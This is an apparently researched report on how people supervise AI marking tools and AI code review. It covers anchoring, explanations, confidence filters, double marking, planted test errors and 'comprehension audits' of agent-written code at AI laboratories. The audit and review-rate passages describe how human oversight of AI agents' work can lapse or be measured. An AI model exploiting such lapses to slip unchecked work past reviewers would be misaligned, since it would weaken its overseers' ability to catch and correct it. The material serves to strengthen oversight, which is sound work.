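Having people decide before they see the AI's evidence may not keep their judgement independent. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who did this ended up agreeing closely with it. Six doctors who worked alongside the AI throughout seemed to keep more of their own judgement. Both groups were tiny, and only the second included trainees.

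A forcing device can also come after the machine's answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants took a short quiz on the assumptions behind the plan. Others considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both exercises, or did neither. According to the abstract, the quiz reduced overreliance most effectively. But quiz takers accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than only one other group, the people who did just the what-if exercise. Their difference from the group that did neither exercise was not significant.

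In a regression in the same paper, quiz takers' odds of an accurate judgement were less than half those of the group without a device. But the regression ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw figures, and it shows participants doing better on tasks with errors, where the raw figures show them doing worse. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in one of the analyses. If the mistake is in the regression, the corrected result would support the quiz, but for now the result is unclear.

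Results from other settings conflict too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing devices did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found such devices make automation bias worse.

For a school, the main drawback of deciding first is that the teacher has to mark the whole essay before the tool can save any time. Suppose an essay takes 6 minutes to mark unaided, 4.6 minutes with a suggested mark, and 6.5 minutes if the teacher marks first and then compares. Marking first on every essay would take longer than working without the tool. Marking first on one essay in five would average about 5 minutes per essay and keep most of the time saved, but it wouldn't directly protect the other four from anchoring.

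### Explanations

*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation from an AI marking tool. The participants were 14 maths teachers at Geniebook, the Singapore education company that funded the study and employs two of its authors. Each teacher had 32 answers from primary-school pupils and could either mark an answer alone or ask for the AI's mark and then keep or change it.

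A staged explanation set out the marking guideline, the rubric and the reasoning at each step. A summary focused on why the answer lost marks. Both carried a high-confidence or low-confidence label. The table includes only answers where teachers looked at the AI's mark.

| Explanation | AI's stated confidence | Wrong marks changed | Correct marks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 57% | 5% |
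| Staged | Low | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% |

Teachers caught slightly fewer errors with staged explanations than with summaries, but they changed far fewer correct marks. The smaller number of wrong changes explains the paper's headline result, a likelihood ratio of 11.5 for staged explanations and 4.60 for summaries. This ratio is the catch rate divided by the false override rate, so it measures how strongly a teacher's change signals that the AI was wrong.

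Reducing needless changes can still improve the final marks. The tool was wrong on about 12 per cent of questions worth two to four marks. To break even on these, by the condition given earlier, teachers must correct wrong marks at about 7 times the rate at which they change correct ones. Staged explanations would exceed this threshold, but summaries would not. On one-mark questions, the tool was wrong only 1.6 per cent of the time, so the threshold is above 60, and both formats fall far below it.

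These calculations assume that the teachers' rates would be the same in ordinary marking, where wrong marks are much rarer than in the study. Each row of the table is also based on at most 56 wrong marks, and probably fewer, because teachers marked many answers themselves. The differences in catch rate could therefore easily be due to chance.

On questions worth three or four marks, teachers worked faster with staged explanations than unaided. They also took 15 to 20 seconds less to overturn a mark with staged explanations than with a summary. On easier questions, teachers were fastest unaided, perhaps because they kept the simplest answers for themselves. One teacher said the AI's mark was probably correct because the AI was using the correct rubric. Uma and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance, since a marker can apply the right rubric wrongly.

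Other research also suggests that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

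Explanations seem to help when a person can check them quickly. In five studies with 731 participants, cited by *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A teacher can confirm at a glance that a pupil left out a dollar sign, but has to read the essay to check a comment that its argument lacks depth. Developers have an advantage because a review tool can support its claim with a test they can run.

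### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Automating routine cases leaves people more time for the rest. In the fact-checking experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, this slightly raised accuracy because the AI's probabilities were a good guide to its errors. In marking, models' stated confidence has been less useful, so schools need another way to decide which marks to check.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, tried several ways of choosing which AI-marked answers a person should check. They had OpenAI's o4-mini model mark the exams of 296 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and compared its marks on 13,616 answers with those of teaching assistants. Their simplest filter accepts the AI's mark if the AI awards at least a chosen share of the credit, and passes the other answers to a person.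 They chose it because earlier studies had found that AI marks correct answers as wrong more often than it marks wrong answers as correct.

In this table, a mark counts as wrong if it differs at all from the teaching assistant's. Many wrong marks differed by only a quarter of a point. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| AI marks accepted | Answers left to people | Accepted marks too low | Accepted marks too high | Share of all wrong AI marks that nobody checks |
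|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 24% | 14% | 100% |
| At least half credit | 53% | 11% | 25% | 45% |
| At least 80% credit | 72% | 1% | 22% | 17% |
| Full credit only | 73% | 0% | 20% | 14% |

With the half-credit filter, people mark about half as many answers, but 36 per cent of the AI marks it accepts are wrong, barely below the 38 per cent for all the AI's marks. People can therefore correct at most 55 per cent of the errors, however carefully they mark the remaining answers.

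Accepting the AI's marks only when it gives full marks eliminates under-marking almost by definition, but one in five of these marks is too high. For example, the AI gave full marks to a chemical equation whose electrical charges didn't balance. No teacher would see that answer again, and students rarely report marks that are too high.

A more elaborate filter predicts each mark from the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and flags marks that differ from the prediction by more than half the available credit. It accepted 85 per cent of the AI's marks, but the share that exactly matched the teaching assistants' marks stayed at 64 per cent. A wrong mark passes this filter if it is close to the predicted mark, such as full credit for a strong student who made a slip. Similarly, a filter based on the model's confidence can't flag errors made with high confidence.

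Marking these exams by hand cost about $2,250, and the AI's marking cost about $100. Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimate a total of $1,225 if people mark half the answers. If the school accepts the AI's marking only for answers it gives full marks, the same calculation gives about $1,740. Neither total includes scanning the papers or dealing with appeals.

### Training, warnings and accountability

Training takes time away from checking, at least at first. The doctors in Pakistan completed 20 hours of AI training, enough time to check 240 essays at five minutes each, and their trial couldn't show whether the training helped.

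Warnings about particular cases, such as the traffic lights that helped doctors in the later trial, have better evidence behind them than general warnings that AI can be wrong. A general warning applies equally to every case, so it may only make supervisors more suspicious of everything. It may not even make them more suspicious. The recruiters and bankers studied by Gaudeul and colleagues were given a warning, but still followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one.

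The aim of the training matters too. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a programme in which people learned by observing others. The training reduced their cognitive biases and made them take more advice. That could help someone who ignores good suggestions, but it is the wrong result for a supervisor who already accepts too much advice.

Uma and colleagues instead propose exercises in which teachers find and correct known AI errors, much as pilots practise for autopilot failures. This would train the skill that supervision requires, but they have not tested the exercises. Reminding people that they are accountable takes almost no time, and it reduced errors in a simulated task run by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. However, that experiment is from 2000 and did not involve checking essays or code.

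### A second, independent check

A second checker helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If two teachers each catch 60 of a tool's 100 errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84. But if 30 of the errors come from a mistake in the grading key both teachers use, neither teacher will find those. If each still catches 60 of the other 70, and their misses among those are unrelated, together they catch only about 69.

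The marking tool in the Singapore study can miss errors that two copies of a model both make. The copies mark each answer separately, and a third model resolves disagreements. Uma and colleagues traced 37 per cent of the remaining errors to a rubric that didn't suit the question and 26 per cent to gaps in the marking guidelines. Both copies use the same rubric and guidelines, so they can give the same wrong mark. In another 21 per cent of cases, the copies didn't follow an instruction, which the third model can miss if both make the same mistake.

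Even so, compared with a single model reasoning step by step, the whole arrangement raised the share of exactly correct marks from 81 to 88 per cent on questions worth two to four marks. The arrangement also selected guidelines and drafted a rubric before marking, so the second marker may explain only part of the improvement.

Running the same model twice mainly shows whether it is consistent. At ETH, a student's total typically differed by about 2 points out of 60 between two runs, but more than a third of the model's marks for individual answers differed from the teaching assistants'. Different models can also make similar mistakes, as all three did on most of the British psychology assignments.

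A second opinion is also less independent if it comes from someone who has seen the first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who made a diagnosis before using the AI then gave it their answers along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs that they influenced it. A school that wants a second model to mark work independently should therefore not show it the teacher's mark or the first model's.

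People and machines may complement each other because they tend to miss different things. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best review agent and the human reviewers each found many bugs that the other missed. The agent and the humans worked separately, so a team could expect similar results only if it also kept the two reviews separate.

A full second check by a person roughly doubles checking time. A second model is much cheaper, at about 34 cents a student for the ETH exam, but somebody still has to resolve the disagreements.

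### Fewer items, with protected time

A school can give teachers more time per script without adding hours by asking them to check fewer scripts. Suppose a teacher has 40 hours for 1,000 scripts, 50 of which have a wrong mark. Checking all of them allows 2.4 minutes each, while checking a random 480 allows 5 minutes each. If the teacher catches 60 per cent of errors in 5 minutes and 25 per cent in 2.4, they will correct about 14 errors by checking the sample and about 12 by checking every script. But if they could catch 35 per cent in 2.4 minutes, checking every script would correct more, at about 17. Checking fewer scripts therefore helps only if rushing would reduce the catch rate by a larger proportion than the time per script, or if the teacher can pick scripts that are more likely to be wrong.

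The evidence is indirect. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people under time pressure were much less likely to correct a chatbot's wrong answer. Testers of Claude Code caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. This suggests limiting how many items a person checks in one sitting, though fatigue may not have caused the decline.

The graders Faas and colleagues studied were frustrated by trying to check every answer. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, but some also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may not be where the errors are. The researchers did not compare lighter and heavier workloads.

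Hours spent on review can't go to teaching or writing code. That time also needs protection, because if a manager fills it with more essays or pull requests, each item gets no more attention than before.

### Ranking the remedies

The strongest evidence is for sending doubtful cases to people, provided the measure of doubt is reliable. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the effect from one large experiment and confirmed it in another. The ETH exam shows how many errors go uncaught when the measure is poor. The next strongest evidence is for adding a second check by a different kind of checker. Review agents found many bugs that people had missed, and the traffic light that helped doctors was based on the judgement of other models.

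Forcing people to think first ranks third. Several experiments have tested it directly, but their results conflict, and the tests with language models have not clearly shown that it helps people catch more errors. Researchers have also tested explanations repeatedly, and the results support them mainly where checking is quick. The evidence for staged explanations in marking comes from 14 teachers.

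General training and reminders of accountability have weaker support, and a lighter workload has the least direct evidence. But several other remedies only work if supervisors have enough time. A teacher who has 15 seconds per answer can't mark each one independently, read a staged explanation and compare a second opinion.

The evidence on forcing devices, warnings about particular cases, accountability and time limits comes from laboratory or online experiments and written cases. Researchers tested filters, staged explanations and double marking by models on real students' answers, and review agents on real code. But those tests ran alongside or after the actual work, and their results were not used to decide students' marks or whether a team adopted a change.

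## How can a school or firm tell whether its supervision works?

A school that changes how its teachers check suggested marks still has to find out whether they now catch more wrong marks. A log of approvals is a poor guide, because it shows the same 200 approvals whether a teacher read all 200 essays and agreed with every suggested mark or submitted the marks without reading anything.

A log can also record careful work that made no difference. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found and removed the invented cases in an AI's draft. The court still received the uncorrected draft. Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible.

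### What the usual indicators can hide

Managers who want more than a log can look at how often supervisors override the machine, how long they take and how much they write, but each figure can have a reassuring or a worrying explanation.

| Indicator | A low figure may mean | A high figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | An accurate machine, or a supervisor who isn't reading | A poor machine, or needless changes |
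| Time per item | Easy items, or clicking through | Careful reading, or an interruption |
| Comments per item | Sound work, or skimming | Real faults, or trivial remarks |

The override rate has the same weakness as the tutors' approval rate for LearnLM's drafts, and setting a target for it makes it even less reliable. If a school announces that it will investigate low override rates and the rate then rises from 4 to 9 per cent, teachers may be correcting more errors, or they may be changing marks from 62 to 63 to look diligent.

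The time a reviewer spends on each item is better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was careful. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word essay takes four minutes to read, so a teacher who approves it after 20 seconds can't have read it all. If the teacher takes six minutes, they may have read it carefully or spent most of that time on something else.

The number of comments a reviewer makes is also an unreliable measure of supervision. Developers who started from GPT-4's code review listed more issues than unaided developers did, but found no more of the issues planted in the code.

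### Fewer comments per line at AI developers

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured human review in 2,135 public GitHub repositories belonging to 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with AI projects. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks. They looked separately at pull requests with traces of AI authorship, such as a coding agent's signature, and at those from 42 "fleet" accounts, which had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter.

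| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 78.0% | 78.8% | 3.90 | 1.82 |
| Trace of AI | – | 71.2% | – | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 48.2% | 19.8% | 1.35 | 0.80 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the June 2026 review rates extend less than one percentage point either way, but the rates can still mislead. The 71.2 per cent for AI-authored changes gives most weight to repositories with many pull requests. When the researchers weighted repositories by their number of regular contributors instead, the gap between changes with and without a trace of AI disappeared. The fall for fleet accounts also depends on which repositories are in the sample. Among those active throughout the study, people reviewed 48.6 per cent of fleet pull requests in March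 2024 and still reviewed 43.6 per cent in June 2026. The researchers defined fleet accounts by volume alone, so the fleet figures don't show how people treat AI-written code.

Comments per line fell by about half even where the review rate held steady. Much of the drop is due to larger changes. The paper's totals imply that the average reviewed change with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewers may have paid less attention to each line, but the researchers didn't exclude generated files that nobody needs to read, and these may account for some of the added lines. The group with no trace of AI probably contains some AI-written code, since many tools leave no trace.

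Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention. They treat such figures as a reason to investigate, and warn that stable figures are not evidence that people understand the code.

### Marked scripts in the examiner's queue

Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes a long-standing method that exam boards use to test their examiners directly. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on the right mark for each. The boards mix these answers, called seeds, at random into the on-screen work of other examiners, who don't know which answers are seeds.

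Seeds typically make up about 5 per cent of an examiner's work, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016). The examiner marks each seed without seeing the mark that senior examiners have agreed for it. The senior examiners also agree on a tolerance (Ofqual, *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking*, 2018). If the agreed mark is 5 out of 8 and the tolerance is one mark, the examiner may give anything from 4 to 6.

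At AQA, one of the boards, the system alerts the examiner and their team leader when a mark falls outside the tolerance. The board stops examiners who aren't applying the mark scheme correctly from marking until the team leader has spoken to them. Boards may also check and correct an examiner's earlier marking. The student who wrote the seed answer receives the mark the senior examiners agreed, so an examiner's error on that answer doesn't affect the student's mark.

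In 2015, examiners gave physics seeds exactly the agreed mark about 95 per cent of the time, according to counts published by Rhead and colleagues. Most physics questions are short and fairly objective, and exact agreement is less likely on questions worth more marks. The rate also depends on which seeds a board chooses. Examiners could agree perfectly on a long question because every seed for it is a blank answer. Dropping the seeds examiners often get wrong will make a board's marking look better, and using too many difficult seeds will make it look worse.

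The agreed mark can also be wrong, which a board might suspect if most examiners give a different one. An examiner who helped choose a seed, or remembers it from an earlier session, will look more accurate than they are.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports test their security staff during normal work too. Most use software that projects a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent of them. The software immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed the false threat, and records the result. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about people who monitor radar.

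The false threats also make targets less rare, which should help counter the low-prevalence effect. The records can show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a security research centre in Zurich, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload found fewer threats after ten minutes. A firm could likewise use planted errors to decide how long a review session should last.

But some projected threats look artificial, and screeners have reported finding them for that reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from a European airport. Threats at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, were not detectably easier.

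About one image in six looked artificial. The researchers estimate that screeners would miss 12.8 per cent of threats instead of 11.7 per cent if none lay at an odd angle, so this flaw inflates the airport's results only slightly. An earlier study by the team found such flaws in about 45 per cent of images of loose items in a tray but only 7 per cent of images of bags, so an airport could avoid many of the flaws by projecting threats onto bags.

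### Planting errors in AI marking and code review

An exam seed tests someone who marks from scratch, so to test a teacher who supervises a marking tool, the school has to attach a wrong suggested mark to the seeded essay and see whether the teacher corrects it.

The most realistic errors are ones the tool has already made. To find them, two experienced teachers could independently mark a random sample of essays and check whether the tool suggested any marks that no competent marker would give. If the tool gave a first-class essay 61, the school can put that essay into other teachers' queues with the 61 and the tool's original comment. A software team can reintroduce a fault it once fixed.

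The planted items should arrive at random and look like the rest of the work. Disguising them is hard in a small school, where teachers know their pupils' work, and easier where teachers mark anonymous essays from a whole year group. In a software team, a colleague would have to submit the planted change as if it were their own.

To measure false overrides, the school should also include essays whose suggested marks it knows are right, and a software team should include code changes it knows are sound.

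Somebody who isn't being tested must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before they cause harm. For an essay, the mark agreed in advance should replace the teacher's mark before the pupil sees it. For code, an automatic block should prevent anyone from merging the planted change, even if a reviewer approves it. A team that can't guarantee this should plant errors only in a separate copy of the project.

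### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a school plants 60 wrong marks and its teachers correct 42, a catch rate of 70 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, is about 57 to 80 per cent. At the same catch rate, the interval would be 48 to 85 per cent with 20 planted errors and 63 to 76 per cent with 200.

The school can therefore be fairly confident that its teachers catch more than half of such errors. If teachers actually catch 70 per cent, the school needs to plant about 50 errors to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they catch more than half.

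Comparing two groups of teachers takes more, because both catch rates are uncertain. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

planted errors per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a catch rate of 70 per cent from one of 50 per cent requires about 90 planted errors in each group (7.85 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04). Distinguishing 70 from 60 per cent requires about 350. If one essay in 20 contains a planted error, a teacher who marks 300 essays a term will see 15, so each group would need six teachers for a full term to reach 90.

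These numbers are too small to rank individuals. A teacher who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 40 and 89 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling enough data and using a large, representative set of threats before judging a screener.

The false override rate needs an even larger sample. If the teachers also change 6 of 300 correct marks, the rate is 2 per cent, with an interval of about 1 to 4 per cent. When a tool gets 5 per cent of marks wrong, teachers improve the result only if their catch rate is more than 19 times their false override rate. With a catch rate of 70 per cent, the ratio is 35 if the false override rate is 2 per cent, but 17.5 if it is 4 per cent. Both rates are within the interval, so even 300 correct marks are too few to show whether the teachers improve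 the result or make it worse.

A school can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors remain. If the teachers corrected 35 real errors in the same essays, a catch rate of 70 per cent implies that there were about 50 and that 15 got through. Given the interval from 57 to 80 per cent, the number missed could be from about 9 to 26.

### Realism, vigilance and trust

That estimate is too optimistic if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. People who invent errors may choose ones they would notice themselves. Reusing the tool's past errors helps, but only with the kinds somebody has already found.

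A school can look for kinds of error that the planted ones leave out by having someone independently mark a random sample of essays that teachers have already approved. This is slow. If the tool gets 5 per cent of marks wrong and teachers miss 30 per cent of those errors, finding 30 missed errors would take about 2,000 essays. A smaller sample could still reveal a common type of error.

Another objection is that people check more carefully only while they expect a test. Exam boards and airports avoid this by planting test items continually, so the extra care becomes part of normal work. But planting also makes errors more common. If a tool gets 1 per cent of marks wrong and the school adds errors to another 5 per cent, teachers see about six times as many errors as they otherwise would. People miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the measured catch rate may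 hold only while the planting continues.

Planted errors can also damage trust. A developer who spends an hour tracing a fault and then learns that a manager planted it may resent the lost time, and may later dismiss a real problem as another test. A school or firm can reduce this resentment by announcing the practice beforehand, revealing each planted error as soon as the person has decided, and reporting results only for whole teams. Exam boards describe seeding publicly without identifying the seeds. But they also stop examiners who fail the checks from marking, and examiners take on the work as a separate paid job. Teachers may react differently, especially if they suspect that the results will affect their appraisals.

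Testing may also benefit staff. If a test shows that nobody can catch a marking tool's errors in two minutes per essay, teachers have evidence that errors get through because the pace is too fast.

### Asking people to explain the work

Planted errors suit work that arrives as separate items. They are harder to use when AI agents write thousands of lines over several weeks and the person in charge never reads most of the changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for such work at AI laboratories, to test whether the people responsible understand what the agents produced.

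Independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the laboratory trains its models, and study it without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice to limit cramming. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but must answer the experts' questions themselves. Each important part of the design, code and process needs at least one team member who can explain it. The team doesn't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands.

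If the team fails, the laboratory must pause every release that depends on the work until the team shows it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its permission to release anything. Individuals face no discipline, which is meant to discourage cheating and scapegoating.

The paper illustrates this with a fictional team whose software automatically promotes the best version of a model. Colleagues have reviewed every pull request, and reviews take a normal amount of time. The team leader explains the design well, then says the ranking excludes any run that stops early. But the code fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails because nobody knows whether this has happened.

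If a share *q* of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, auditing *n* projects at random will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. A 99 per cent chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of the projects would fail, and 90 if one in 20 would.

Nobody has piloted the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. They acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits didn't work. An audit also tests mainly what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. A developer could explain a change well and still have overlooked a fault in it.

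A school could try a much smaller version. Once a week, a colleague picks an essay for which a teacher approved the tool's suggested mark that day, hides the tool's comment, and asks the teacher why the essay deserved that mark. A teacher who can't say anything specific about the essay probably didn't read it closely.
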